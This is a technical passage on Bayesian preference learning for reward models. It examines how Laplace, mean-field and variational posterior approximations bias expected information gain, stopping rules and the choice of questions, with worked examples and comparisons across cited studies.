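The Laplace approximation is nearly right when the options barely differ, because the answer only slightly reweights the prior. When they differ greatly, the answer removes almost all of the prior's mass on one side of a boundary. As the difference x grows from 1 to 10, the exact posterior hardly changes, but the Laplace peak moves towards zero and its variance shrinks. The EIG rule gives higher scores to decisive questions, which cause this error.

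A second answer in the opposite direction removes most of the error. If the person chooses A once and B once at x = 1, the posterior is symmetric around zero, and its exact variance is 0.81, while the Laplace approximation gives 0.76. Skewness is therefore mainly a problem along directions in which every answer so far has gone the same way. A learner that spreads ten questions over several features will have many such directions.

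The peak becomes less representative of the posterior as the number of parameters grows. With a standard Gaussian prior in ten dimensions and ten decisive answers that each fix the sign of one weight, the peak stays at the origin, while the mean moves by 0.80 along every axis and ends up 2.5 away. Kuss and Rasmussen simulated an extreme version with 767 correlated dimensions, truncated so that every coordinate had to be positive. The peak remained at zero, but a Gaussian fitted the samples of a single coordinate very well when it had the right mean and variance instead of being centred on the peak.

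The Laplace approximation can also distort the choice of prior. Many learners choose the prior's width by maximising Z, the probability that the model gave to the observed answers. After one answer, the exact Z is one half for a symmetric prior of any width, so the answer carries no information about the width. At x = 1, however, the Laplace estimate of Z is 0.50 for a prior standard deviation of 1, 0.42 for 5 and 0.28 for 50. A learner that maximises this estimate would favour narrow priors without any evidence for them.

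### Comparisons with sampled posteriors

The two studies that established how the Laplace approximation behaves concern classification, but the same mathematics applies to preference questions, with x as the input and the person's answer as the label. Both studies use Gaussian processes, in which the unknown function has a separate value at every input and the prior makes the values at nearby inputs similar. The number of unknowns grows with the data, so the posterior need not approach a Gaussian as answers accumulate. The problem is milder for a linear reward with a few features and many answers.

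Kuss and Rasmussen compared Laplace and expectation propagation with long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, using a probit model for the labels. Their tasks included classifying radar returns, with 441 settings of the prior, and telling handwritten threes from fives, with 767 training images. Expectation propagation agreed closely with the samples, but Laplace gave means that were much too small and predictions that Kuss and Rasmussen call "overly cautious". For one training image, expectation propagation gave one class a probability below 0.1%, while Laplace gave it about 18%. The prior standard deviation in that comparison was about 28, so most labels nearly ruled out every latent value of the wrong sign and did little else.

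They then ran ten-fold cross-validation on six standard data sets, measuring the error rate and the information, which is the average number of bits by which the predicted probabilities beat guessing from the class frequencies. On a data set about the sex of crabs, both methods misclassified 2.0% of cases, but Laplace scored 0.68 bits and expectation propagation 0.91. On sonar data, Laplace scored 0.44 bits with a 15.4% error rate, and expectation propagation scored 0.54 bits with a 13.9% error rate. The two methods were practically equal on the breast cancer and diabetes data. The error rate depends only on whether the predicted mean has the right sign, which Laplace usually gets right. A system that only has to guess which option a person prefers may therefore lose little by using Laplace, but a learner that chooses questions by EIG needs the probabilities themselves.

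Nickisch and Rasmussen extended the comparison to seven approximations and 96 trials, covering every combination of six data sets, two answer models and eight kinds of prior. For each trial they recorded the most information each method extracted under any of 256 prior settings. Laplace fell below the median method in 54 trials, while expectation propagation and the full Gaussian fit under reverse KL never did. Reverse KL made predictions slightly too confident, whereas Laplace makes them too cautious, although both understate the variance. The choice of method made little difference when the posterior was nearly Gaussian.

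One of their figures shows five Gaussians fitted to the same two-parameter posterior, with a KL divergence for each:

| Gaussian | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Exact mean and covariance | 0.118 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.118 |
| Reverse KL fit | 0.161 |
| Laplace | 0.557 |
| Separate lower bound for each answer | 3.546 |

The caption does not give the direction of the divergence, but it must be forward, KL(p‖q). The Gaussian with the exact mean and covariance has the lowest value, as it must under forward KL, whereas the reverse KL fit would have the lowest under KL(q‖p). The ranking therefore favours expectation propagation, which aims to match moments. The reverse KL fit is still close behind it, which supports the earlier point that a full-covariance variational Gaussian does limited harm on a single-peaked posterior.

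The last row is also a variational method, and it performs far worse than Laplace. It replaces the probability of each answer with a simple lower bound whose logarithm is quadratic, then adjusts the bounds. For probit answers, the bound has a fixed width, which amounts to setting every cᵢ to 1, its largest value. In the one-answer example, the Gaussian has the same centre as Laplace, 1.85, but its variance is 0.96, a tenth of the exact figure. Its predicted chance of the same answer is 0.91, correct to two decimal places. The prediction depends only on m/√(1 + v), so a mean and a variance that are both far too small can still give the right probability. Good predictions of a person's answers are therefore weak evidence that a learner's uncertainty about the reward is right.

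Speed was the main argument for Laplace in 2008. Nickisch and Rasmussen reported that expectation propagation took 10 times as long as Laplace, the reverse KL fit 150 times as long and sampling more than 500 times as long. These ratios matter little for a linear reward with ten features, where all the methods are fast.

The Laplace approximation has the same weakness with preference data. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) proved that the exact posterior is a skewed generalisation of a Gaussian process when the prior is a Gaussian process and preference answers follow a probit model. They compared this posterior with the Laplace approximation in a search for the best option. In a one-dimensional test with seven initial comparisons, the Laplace approximation greatly underestimated both the mean and the spread of the reward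 at some inputs. By the second new question, the learner using the exact posterior proposed a point close to the best option, while the learner using Laplace proposed one at the edge of the search range.

Benavoli and colleagues repeated this test 20 times, each time starting with ten random comparisons and asking 100 more questions, and the exact posterior always did better. Both learners had the same fixed prior settings, chosen to suit Laplace, so only the approximation could explain the difference. The exact method also did better on six standard test functions, although there each learner tuned its own prior. These results imply less for reward learning because the simulated person never made a mistake, which makes the cuts as sharp as possible, and because the goal was to find one good option, not to learn the whole reward function.

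Expectation propagation only partly avoids the problem. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) fits the exact, Laplace and expectation propagation posteriors to 45 comparisons among 25 points. The exact posterior for the difference in reward between two options is strongly skewed, and neither approximation reproduces the skew. This is compatible with the good results in the classification studies, because a Gaussian can have the right mean and variance and still miss the skew. In the one-answer example, expectation propagation matches the exact mean and variance but puts the chance of the same answer at 0.88 instead of 0.91.

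### Corrections for skewness

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the usual justification for Laplace approximations, gives little support for using one in a preference learner that stops after ten questions. *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations* (2023) explains that, under the classical form of the theorem, the posterior of a sufficiently regular model converges to a Gaussian as data accumulate. *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026), which applies a skew correction to a different class of models, notes that skewness and heavy tails are not uncommon in practice.

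One such correction adds a term based on the third derivative of the log-likelihood at the peak, as *Bayesian Discrepancy Measure* (2025) describes. Another needs no extra derivatives. Pozza, Durante and Szabo (2024), in *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions*, start from any symmetric approximation, such as the Laplace Gaussian, and change only how it generates samples:

1. Draw w from the Gaussian and find its mirror image on the other side of the peak, w′ = 2ŵ − w.
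2. Compute p̃(w) and p̃(w′), the prior times the probability of the answers at each point.
3. Keep w with probability p̃(w)/(p̃(w) + p̃(w′)), and otherwise use w′.

The unknown constant Z cancels in the ratio, so a preference learner can already compute everything these steps require. In an application with 30,524 observations and 62 parameters, 10,000 draws took 8 seconds, compared with about an hour for a standard sampling program.

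Pozza and colleagues proved that the corrected distribution is never further from the exact posterior than the original, measured by total variation, either KL divergence or an α-divergence. With a fixed number of parameters, their bound on the error shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. In simulations with a one-parameter model of count data, the total variation error fell at close to these rates, roughly as n^−0.48 for Laplace and n^−1.04 for the corrected version.

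The guarantee covers the distribution as a whole but not its variance. In the one-answer example, the correction clearly improves the learner's predictions, raising the mean from 1.85 to 2.87 and the chance of the same answer from 0.77 to 0.89. But it lowers the variance from 5.47 to 4.43, when the variance should rise to 9.70, which makes the learner even more overconfident about the weights. The variance falls because swapping a point for its mirror image does not change its distance from the peak, so the average squared distance from the peak stays at 5.47. When the mean moves 1.02 away from the peak, the variance around the mean must drop by 1.02², or 1.04.

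The next table collects the results for one answer in favour of A at x = 1, with the prior N(0, 25).

| Distribution | Mean of w | Variance of w | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.91 | 9.70 | 0.91 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.91 | 9.70 | 0.88 |
| Laplace | 1.85 | 5.47 | 0.77 |
| Laplace with skew correction | 2.87 | 4.43 | 0.89 |
| Separate lower bound for each answer | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
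| MAP estimate | 1.85 | 0 | 0.97 |

Exact sampling can replace all of these approximations when the reward is linear and the answers are probit. Benavoli and colleagues also sample from the exact posterior in the Gaussian process case, and their method ran faster than their Laplace version. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) still describes exact models as a recent development and leaves combining them with its own rule for choosing questions to future work.

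### Why a MAP estimate gives every question a value of zero

A learner that keeps only the MAP estimate uses a q that puts all its probability on ŵ. Each average in the EIG formula is then just the value at that point, so for probit answers

EIG(x) = h(Φ(ŵ·x)) − h(Φ(ŵ·x)) = 0

where h is again the entropy of a two-way answer.

The result holds for every x and after any number of answers, and it also holds for the logistic model. If asking a question carries any penalty, the stopping rule ends the session before the first question. Without a penalty, all candidate questions tie, and rounding error or list order determines which one is asked.

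Learners with a point estimate therefore need another score. A common choice is the first entropy term alone, h(Φ(ŵ·x)), the entropy of the predicted answer. Researchers call this uncertainty sampling. The score peaks at one bit when ŵ·x = 0, where the two options have equal estimated reward.

Such ties arise in two different ways. Suppose the estimate for the kitchen robot is ŵ = (0.5, 1.5), with weights on speed and on distance from obstacles. A question with x = (3, −1) compares a much faster motion with one that stays further from the obstacles, and under ŵ the two advantages cancel. A question with x = (0.03, −0.01) compares two almost identical motions. Both questions have ŵ·x = 0 and score exactly one bit.

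Only the first question is worth asking. If the user's real weights are (1.5, 0.5), they will almost certainly choose A in the first question, which would reveal the error in ŵ. In the second, they would choose A only 52% of the time, because the difference is too small to notice. If the learner's actual uncertainty were a variance of 1 for each weight, the EIG would be about 0.69 bits for the first question and 0.0005 bits for the second. The second entropy term distinguishes the two questions, but it doesn't help a learner that has only a point estimate.

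In a large pool of candidates, the entropy score tends to favour uninformative ties between nearly identical options. The size of ŵ·x is at most the length of ŵ times the length of x, and x is short when the options are nearly identical, so such a pair is close to a tie whatever the weights. Two very different options score as well only if their differences almost cancel out under ŵ. Volume removal, an older criterion, has a similar fault, since it rates identical options among its best choices.

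The entropy score also doesn't account for which directions the learner has already explored, because a MAP estimate doesn't contain that information. Suppose there are three weights and ŵ = (2, 0, 0). Questions about the second weight alone and questions about the third alone are both predicted ties, so both score one bit, even if the person has answered twenty questions about the second weight and none about the third. The Laplace approximation, for all its errors, would distinguish them, because the variance of the third weight is still that of the prior.

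### Last-layer Laplace approximations

With a neural reward model, a Laplace approximation over all the parameters is usually too expensive. A frequent compromise applies it only to the last layer. Split the network into its earlier layers, which turn an option into a list of features f(option; θ), and a final layer that computes a weighted sum of those features with weights v. The reward is

R = v · f(option; θ)

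The learner first trains the whole network to get point estimates of θ and v. It then freezes θ at its estimate θ̂ and uses the learned features to define the query direction, x = f(A; θ̂) − f(B; θ̂). The remaining steps follow the algorithm above, with v in place of w. The learner sums the curvature from each answer at the peak and inverts the result to get the covariance matrix of v. For a last layer with 512 features, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, regardless of how many parameters the earlier layers contain.

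The full approximate posterior is thus a Gaussian over v multiplied by a point mass at θ̂, and the zero-EIG argument applies to the point mass. The score measures what an answer would reveal about v if θ̂ were exactly right, and gives no weight to learning that the features are wrong.

Suppose the training comparisons never involved noise, and the earlier layers learned to ignore how loud the robot is. Two motions that differ only in loudness then have the same features, so x = 0, and the learner predicts an even split and an EIG of zero. The person may care a lot about noise, but no setting of v can express that. The EIG rule will never select the question that would reveal it.

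Freezing θ also narrows the distribution over v. If the joint posterior is roughly Gaussian around the peak, the last-layer approximation gives each combination of last-layer weights the variance it would have if the earlier layers were known exactly. Mean-field approximations make the same error. If a last-layer weight has a correlation of 0.9 with one frozen parameter, freezing that parameter cuts the weight's variance to 19% of its true value, and correlations with other frozen parameters can cut it further.

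## How understated variance lowers expected information gain and stops the questions

If an approximate posterior has the right mean but too little variance, the learner underestimates the expected information gain from its questions. Once little uncertainty remains, this estimate falls in proportion to the variance. A learner that requires a minimum expected gain for each question then stops early, while one with a fixed number of questions asks them all. If the approximation also gets the mean wrong, as the Laplace approximation does after a single answer, the learner can overestimate the gain even though its posterior is too narrow.

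### The value of a question as a function of variance

Write m and s² for the mean and variance of w·x under a Gaussian q. For probit answers, Houlsby and colleagues derive

EIG(x) ≈ h(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))) − C/√(s² + C²) · exp(−m²/(2(s² + C²)))

where C² = π ln 2 / 2, or about 1.09. The first term, the entropy of the predicted answer, is exact for a Gaussian q. The second, the average noise entropy, has no exact formula, so Houlsby and colleagues replace the curve h(Φ(w·x)) with a bell curve of nearly the same shape, which is never off by more than 0.003 bits.

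At m = 0 the learner expects either answer with equal probability, and the formula reduces to

EIG = 1 − C/√(s² + C²) bits

For small s² this is close to s²/(π ln 2), or 0.46 · s².

| Variance s² | EIG in bits | 0.46 · s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.459 |
| 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A learner that understates the standard deviation by half therefore estimates a question's value at about a quarter of its true value when s² is small. When s² is large, the error matters much less. Understating a variance of 100 as 25 lowers the EIG only from 0.90 to 0.80 bits, because almost any answer would be informative. Understated variance thus matters most late in a session, when the learner is deciding whether to stop.

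Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, reach the same proportionality for more general models. For one question, their approximate upper bound on the EIG, in nats, is half the trace of the product of the Fisher information and the posterior covariance. The Fisher information measures how sharply the answer probabilities change as the parameters change. For a probit answer, the trace is F · s². At a predicted tie, F is 2/π, so the bound is s²/π nats, which is again 0.46 · s² bits. F falls from 0.64 at a predicted margin of 0 to 0.44 at a margin of 1 and 0.13 at a margin of 2, so the bound depends on the mean as well as the variance. Kirsch and Gal warn that the Gaussian approximation behind the bound can be arbitrarily bad, and that one of its steps probably fails when there is little data.

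### The stopping theorem

Bıyık and colleagues (2019) subtract a cost c(x), in bits, from the expected information gain (EIG) of each question. They prove that the learner should stop if and only if the highest available value of EIG(x) − c(x) is negative.

The proof in one direction is short. If the best difference is zero or more, asking that question does not lower the expected total, so there is no reason to stop. For the other direction, suppose every difference is negative and consider any list of further questions:

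1. The information from the whole list is the information from the first answer, plus what the second adds to the first, and so on.
2. An answer adds no more information after other answers than it would have given on its own, because the earlier answers may already have covered some of it. This property is called submodularity.
3. The net value of the list is therefore at most the sum of the net values that its questions have now. All of these are negative, so the list loses more than it gains.

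This argument covers lists of questions that the learner fixes in advance, but an active learner chooses its second question after getting the first answer. Step 2 can then fail. The 2020 article dropped its claim about greedy questioning because of the same difficulty.

The stopping rule can end questioning too early even with the exact posterior, so the approximation is not always the cause. Suppose a person cares about only one of two features, noise or speed, with equal probability, and is equally likely to want more or less of it. A comparison that varies only one feature gets a clear answer if the person cares about that feature and a random one otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 bits. Asking directly which feature matters, with a 12% chance of a wrong reply, is worth 0.47 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, the rule stops at once because neither question gains that much.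 But asking which feature matters and then comparing two options on that feature would gain 0.47 + 0.88 = 1.35 bits, more than the combined penalty of 1.2. The direct question is not a preference query, but the theorem does not depend on the type of question.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments: a linear dynamical system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and an arm that reaches past obstacles. They assigned a lower cost to questions whose options differ mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret. They set the constant part of the cost, ε, using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found when the learned weights stopped improving, defined as their alignment with the true weights staying within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They recorded the ε that would have stopped the questions at that point and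 applied the average to 100 new users. In every environment, the rule stopped the questions with a nearly optimal total of information minus cost, and they found the same with a constant cost per question.

These simulations are weak evidence about overconfident learners. The learner drew its samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, so it did not systematically understate variance as a mean-field fit does. Tuning ε on the learner's own scores could also hide such an error. If all the EIG values were too low by a factor of three, the tuned constant cost would be too low by the same factor, and the learner would still stop at the right time. The errors would not cancel if the cost were set independently of the scores, for example from the value of the user's time.

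### How many questions the learner loses

Suppose a learner is uncertain about one weight, with a true variance of 1, and asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits. The options also differ in a feature whose weight the learner already knows, so it can balance every question to make the predicted answer a tie. Each answer then adds about 2/π, or 0.64, to the precision (1 divided by the variance). That amount is the curvature that an answer with zero margin contributes in the Laplace algorithm.

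| Question | Variance before the answer | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.094 |

The learner asks five questions and then stops, having gained 0.87 bits for a total cost of 0.5. The number of questions depends on how the learner updates its posterior. If it matches the exact mean and variance after each answer, as expectation propagation does, its variance shrinks slightly more slowly, so it asks six.

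Now suppose the learner's approximation gives the weight a variance of 0.25. The learner then calculates an expected information gain of 0.098 bits for the first question, just below the threshold for asking, and stops immediately. The true variance is still 1, and it would have taken five more answers to reduce it to 0.24, about the value the approximation already gives. Because the learner has stopped, it receives no more answers that could contradict its estimate.

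The mean-field approximation can easily cause an error of this size. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, it gave each weight a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. The estimated expected information gain from a question about one of those weights alone would then be 0.08 bits instead of 0.28.

At other costs, the number of questions the learner loses depends on whether the error persists. The next table compares a learner with the correct variance to two that start with a quarter of it. One makes the error only at the start and then adds the right precision after each answer. The other refits its approximation after every answer and gets a quarter of the true variance each time.

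| Cost in bits | Questions with the correct variance | Questions after a single error | Questions with a persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 70 | 65 | 17 |

A single error has the same effect as four or five answers the learner never received, so it matters little in a long session. A persistent error shortens a long session by about three quarters, and the learner stops with four times the variance it would otherwise have accepted. Reducing the burden of each question does not remove this proportional loss.

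The theorem doesn't help here because the learner applies it to q. The rule would be right if people's weights varied as q describes. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) likewise calls the EIG criterion normative only with respect to the current approximation of the posterior, for a learner that keeps a finite set of candidate rules. A question has zero EIG if all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, even when the true rule is missing from the set and predicts the opposite.

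Understated variance also lowers a question's value when that value is measured in reward instead of bits. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus the cost of asking. Both expected values come from the agent's current beliefs. Suppose a robot must choose between two motions, and its estimate of the difference in reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Learning the exact difference would be worth 0.20 units of reward on average, because the robot would sometimes switch to the other motion. If the robot believes the standard deviation is 0.5, that value drops to 0.04. Here the value falls by a larger factor than the variance does, because the narrower posterior also makes a switch look less likely.

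### What changes with a fixed number of questions

Many studies fix the number of questions. In the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, each participant answered 15 questions from each of two methods, so the study did not test the stopping rule on people. When the number is fixed, a learner that underestimates every question's expected information gain by the same factor still asks the same questions in the same order, because the ranking of the questions stays the same. The errors of real approximations usually differ by direction, which changes the ranking.

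Even understating every variance by the same factor can change which question the learner asks, if some questions carry a larger penalty than others. Suppose question 1 has a variance of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 bits, while question 2 has a variance of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.02 bits. Both are predicted ties. Their net values, expected information gain minus the penalty, are 0.18 and 0.15 bits, so the learner should ask question 1. If it believes that both variances are a quarter of their true size, the net values become −0.002 and 0.033 bits, and it asks question 2. A narrower posterior lowers the expected gains but not the penalties, so the penalties have more influence on the choice.

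Some systems combine a stopping rule with a limit on the number of questions. The procedure recommended in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) stops when a bound computed from the posterior falls to 0.10 or when it reaches a maximum number of comparisons. In one simulated setting, it asked 14 additional questions on average, and the bound ended 68% of the runs while the limit ended the rest. The rule was cautious in this setting, since only 0.4% of the runs ended by the bound lost more than the tolerated 5% of value. But the maximum only protects the user from too many questions, and a minimum would be needed to keep an overconfident learner from stopping too early.

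### Estimating the gain from an approximate updated posterior

A learner can also estimate how much it would learn from each answer by approximating the posterior that would follow. The approximation introduces another error, which always lowers the estimate if the rest of the calculation is exact.

*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) gives the method. Write q(w | y, x) for the approximate posterior after answer y to question x. Then

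EIG(x) ≥ average of [log₂ q(w | y, x) − log₂ p(w | D)]

where the average is over weights w drawn from the current posterior and answers y that a person with those weights would give. If the exact updated posterior p(w | y, x, D) replaces q, the right-hand side equals the EIG. Subtracting one from the other leaves the gap:

EIG(x) − bound = average over y of KL(p(w | y, x, D)‖q(w | y, x))

This is the forward KL divergence, averaged over the possible answers. It is never negative, so the approximation can only lower the estimate. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, still uses the bound and notes that it stays valid however poor the fit is, but a valid lower bound can still be useless for deciding when to stop.

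The gap is large when q has thin tails, because the divergence averages −ln q over the exact updated posterior. For a Gaussian q, −ln q grows with the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that penalty at every point away from the mean. For example, with one weight and a standard Gaussian prior, a question with x = 1 is worth 0.279 bits. In this example, q is a Gaussian with the same mean as the exact updated posterior, and only its variance changes.

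| Variance of q relative to the exact update | Lower bound on the EIG, in bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 1 | 0.276 |
| 0.75 | 0.243 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.25 | −0.888 |

With the right variance, the bound is only 0.002 bits below the true EIG, because a symmetric distribution replaces a slightly lopsided one. Halving the variance puts the bound four fifths below the true EIG, while doubling it puts the bound about half below. With a quarter of the variance, the bound is negative, though no question can have a negative EIG. A learner that used this bound as its EIG estimate would stop asking questions even if there were no penalty for asking.

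If q gives zero probability to something the exact update allows, the bound falls to minus infinity. *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* (2026) therefore requires q to give positive probability to every event with positive probability under the true posterior. *TestBED* warns that when the parameters lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, a density over the whole space can make the estimated gain arbitrarily large and the bound meaningless. Robots that restrict their weight vectors to length one would face this problem if they fitted an ordinary Gaussian to all the coordinates.

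The estimate depends heavily on how the learner fits q. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* chooses q by maximising the bound itself, which is the same as minimising the average forward KL. A Gaussian fitted this way has the exact variance, so in the example above it would give 0.276 bits. Fitting q by reverse KL and then inserting it in the bound gives a lower value. The paper's appendix fits a Gaussian by reverse KL to a mixture of two peaks with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. When the distance between the peaks passes about 3.18, the fit drops one of them and the estimate changes abruptly, so two nearly identical questions could get very different scores.

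Forward KL does not help if q cannot represent correlations. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to choose a sequence of questions and then estimate the posterior. They prove that their training objective is a lower bound on the total information from the sequence, and that the gap is again an average forward KL. But their posterior treats the parameters as independent. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the questions cut the variance along one direction from 1.9 to 0.1, a gain of 2.12 bits. The variance of each individual weight fell only from 1.9 to 1, so the best independent approximation gives a gain of 0.93 bits. The missing 1.20 bits come from the correlation that the questions created. Huang and colleagues note that their network could represent the full joint distribution by predicting one parameter after another, but they leave this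 to future work.

A low estimate of the gain and a narrow starting posterior can also occur together. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) describes a standard sequential method that fits a mean-field q by maximising the bound, asks the best question and then uses q as the prior for the next round. In the next round, the bound is a lower bound on the information gain under q. If q understates the variance in the direction of the next question, that gain is already too low, and the gap between the bound and the gain lowers the estimate further.

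In other combinations, the errors cancel. Suppose a learner fits the current and updated posteriors from scratch, gets a quarter of the true variance in both, and subtracts one entropy from the other. For Gaussians, the missing variance lowers both entropies by one bit, so the difference is correct. This learner would stop at the right time despite being badly overconfident about the weights. The errors cancel only if they are proportionally the same before and after the answer. That generally won't be true of a mean-field fit, because each answer can change the correlations.

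For A-or-B questions, a learner can compute EIG without the updated posterior by using the form from Houlsby and colleagues. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* recommends working with the distribution of answers when an answer has far fewer dimensions than the parameters. In its preference benchmark, where a simulated person answers on a slider, the squared bias was 0.001 for an estimator based on the answer distribution, 0.043 for the lower bound and 0.084 for the Laplace approximation.

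### When a narrower posterior raises the estimate

The Laplace approximation can err in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a weight with the prior N(0, 25) and one answer in favour of A at x = 1, Laplace understates both the mean and the variance of the posterior. The next table gives the EIG of asking the same question again and the two entropies that make it up, all in bits.

| Distribution over the weight | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average noise entropy | EIG |
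|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and variance | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and Laplace's variance | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Laplace | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The middle rows show why Laplace's estimate is about twice the true value. A Gaussian with the exact mean and variance gives 0.36 bits, which is already too high, because it misses the posterior's steep left edge and so gives too much probability to negative weights. Replacing its variance with Laplace's lowers the estimate to 0.21, as the usual account predicts. Moving its mean down to the posterior's peak then raises the estimate to 0.47, because the person's answer looks much less certain. With Laplace's variance, the estimate would be too low only if the mean were above about 3.75, and the exact mean is 3.91.

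Suppose the learner repeats the question and the person chooses A again. The true value of asking a third time is 0.13 bits, but the Laplace approximation puts it at 0.39. If no other question is available and the learner only asks questions worth more than 0.2 bits, a learner with the exact posterior stops here. The Laplace learner asks again, even though it should already be able to predict the answer.

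If the person instead chooses B the second time, the posterior becomes symmetric and the overestimate disappears. The expected information gain from the next question is then 0.23 bits under the Laplace approximation, and the true value is 0.24.

Laplace also overestimated the EIG in an epidemiology example in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*. The task was to choose two times for counting infections in a population, to learn the infection rate. The Laplace estimate's average error was about 30% larger than that of a lower bound with the same family of distributions. Both methods still chose times with a high EIG, so bias in the estimates did little harm to the choice of experiment. A stopping rule would be more sensitive to bias because it compares the estimate itself with a cost.

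For a Gaussian q, a smaller variance of w·x means a lower EIG if the mean of w·x stays the same. If the mean also moves towards zero, the EIG can rise. For other shapes, variance is a poor guide to EIG even when the mean is fixed. Suppose w·x is 0 for 99% of people, and +10 or −10 with equal probability for the rest. The variance is 1, but the EIG is only 0.01 bits because nearly everyone would answer at random. If w·x is instead +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the variance falls to 0.25, but the EIG is 0.11 bits, about ten times as much.

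## How the questions come to be aimed at the wrong part of reward space

An approximation can also change which questions the learner prefers, because it distorts uncertainty in some directions of reward space more than in others. A mean-field Gaussian gives too little variance to directions the learner has asked little about and often too much to directions it has covered, so the learner keeps asking about what it already knows. If an approximation keeps only one of two posterior peaks, the learner undervalues the question that would distinguish them. In both cases, the answers it then collects do little to correct the error.

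### Where a mean-field fit overstates variance

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field inference, which has a reputation for understating variance, can also overstate predictive variance. The paper studies linear regression, where each observation is w·x plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and the prior gives every weight the same variance τ². The exact posterior is then a Gaussian. With P weights, its covariance matrix Σ has P perpendicular principal directions, with variances δ₁, …, δ_P.

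The mean-field variance dᵢ of weight i satisfies

1/dᵢ = aᵢ₁/δ₁ + aᵢ₂/δ₂ + … + aᵢP/δP

where aᵢⱼ is the squared component of principal direction j along the axis of weight i. These shares add up to one, so dᵢ is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. It is the same number as the 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ of the earlier formula, but this version makes the source of the error easier to see. The true variance of the weight is the ordinary weighted average with the same shares. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary one, and small values dominate it. For 0.1 and 1 with equal shares, the ordinary mean is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

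The value 0.18 is too low for the weight but higher than 0.1, the smaller of the two exact variances. Odgers and colleagues prove that, in general, the mean-field variance is never too small along the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest. They also prove that R, the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance along a principal direction, averages 1 over all P principal directions, so any understatement in one direction forces an overstatement in another.

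Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the balance, but the fitting procedure suggests one. The learner can multiply all the mean-field variances by a common factor t, which changes the reverse KL divergence by ½(t − 1) times the sum of the ratios R, minus ½P ln t. At the best fit, no value of t can lower the divergence, so the ratios must sum to P.

Their main theorem concerns inputs that resemble the training data. Averaged over the N training inputs,

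mean-field variance of w·x − exact variance of w·x = σ²/(Nτ²) · (total exact variance − total mean-field variance)

where each total is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. The mean-field total is never larger than the exact one, so the right-hand side is never negative. On familiar inputs, the fit overstates the variance on average, and it does so because it understates the variance of the individual weights.

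For a preference learner, the training inputs are the query directions of past questions. If the theorem carries over, mean-field inference overvalues repeats of old questions and must therefore undervalue new ones. The harmonic mean and the balance of ratios hold for any Gaussian posterior, so they hold approximately when the preference posterior is close to Gaussian. The main theorem needs one change, because every regression observation adds the same precision, 1/σ², along its input, while each probit answer adds its own curvature cᵢ. The same algebra then gives an average over past questions weighted by cᵢ, so near-ties and surprising answers count more than predictable ones. All of these results are approximate for probit answers, and they are least reliable when there are only a few answers and the posterior is most lopsided.

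### Two directions with the same score

Take two features and a prior variance of 1 in every direction. The learner has asked about 14 questions along (1, 1)/√2, which cut the exact variance there to 0.1. It has asked nothing along (1, −1)/√2, where the variance is still 1. Suppose the posterior is roughly Gaussian and every candidate question is a predicted tie. The mean-field variance of each weight is 0.18, and because the two are equal, the variance along every direction is 0.18. The closed-form score from Houlsby and colleagues then gives:

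| Direction of the question | Exact variance | True EIG in bits | Mean-field variance | Mean-field EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2, asked before | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.074 |
| (1, −1)/√2, never asked | 1.00 | 0.278 | 0.18 | 0.074 |

The neglected question is worth more than six times as much as the familiar one, but the learner scores them equally. The ratios R are 1.82 and 0.18, which average to 1, as the balance requires.

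Suppose the learner now keeps asking about the first direction until the exact variance there is 0.05, which takes about 16 more answers. The mean-field variance falls to 0.095 in every direction, and both scores fall to 0.041 bits. The second direction now looks settled, although none of the answers gave any information about it and a question about it would still yield 0.278 bits.

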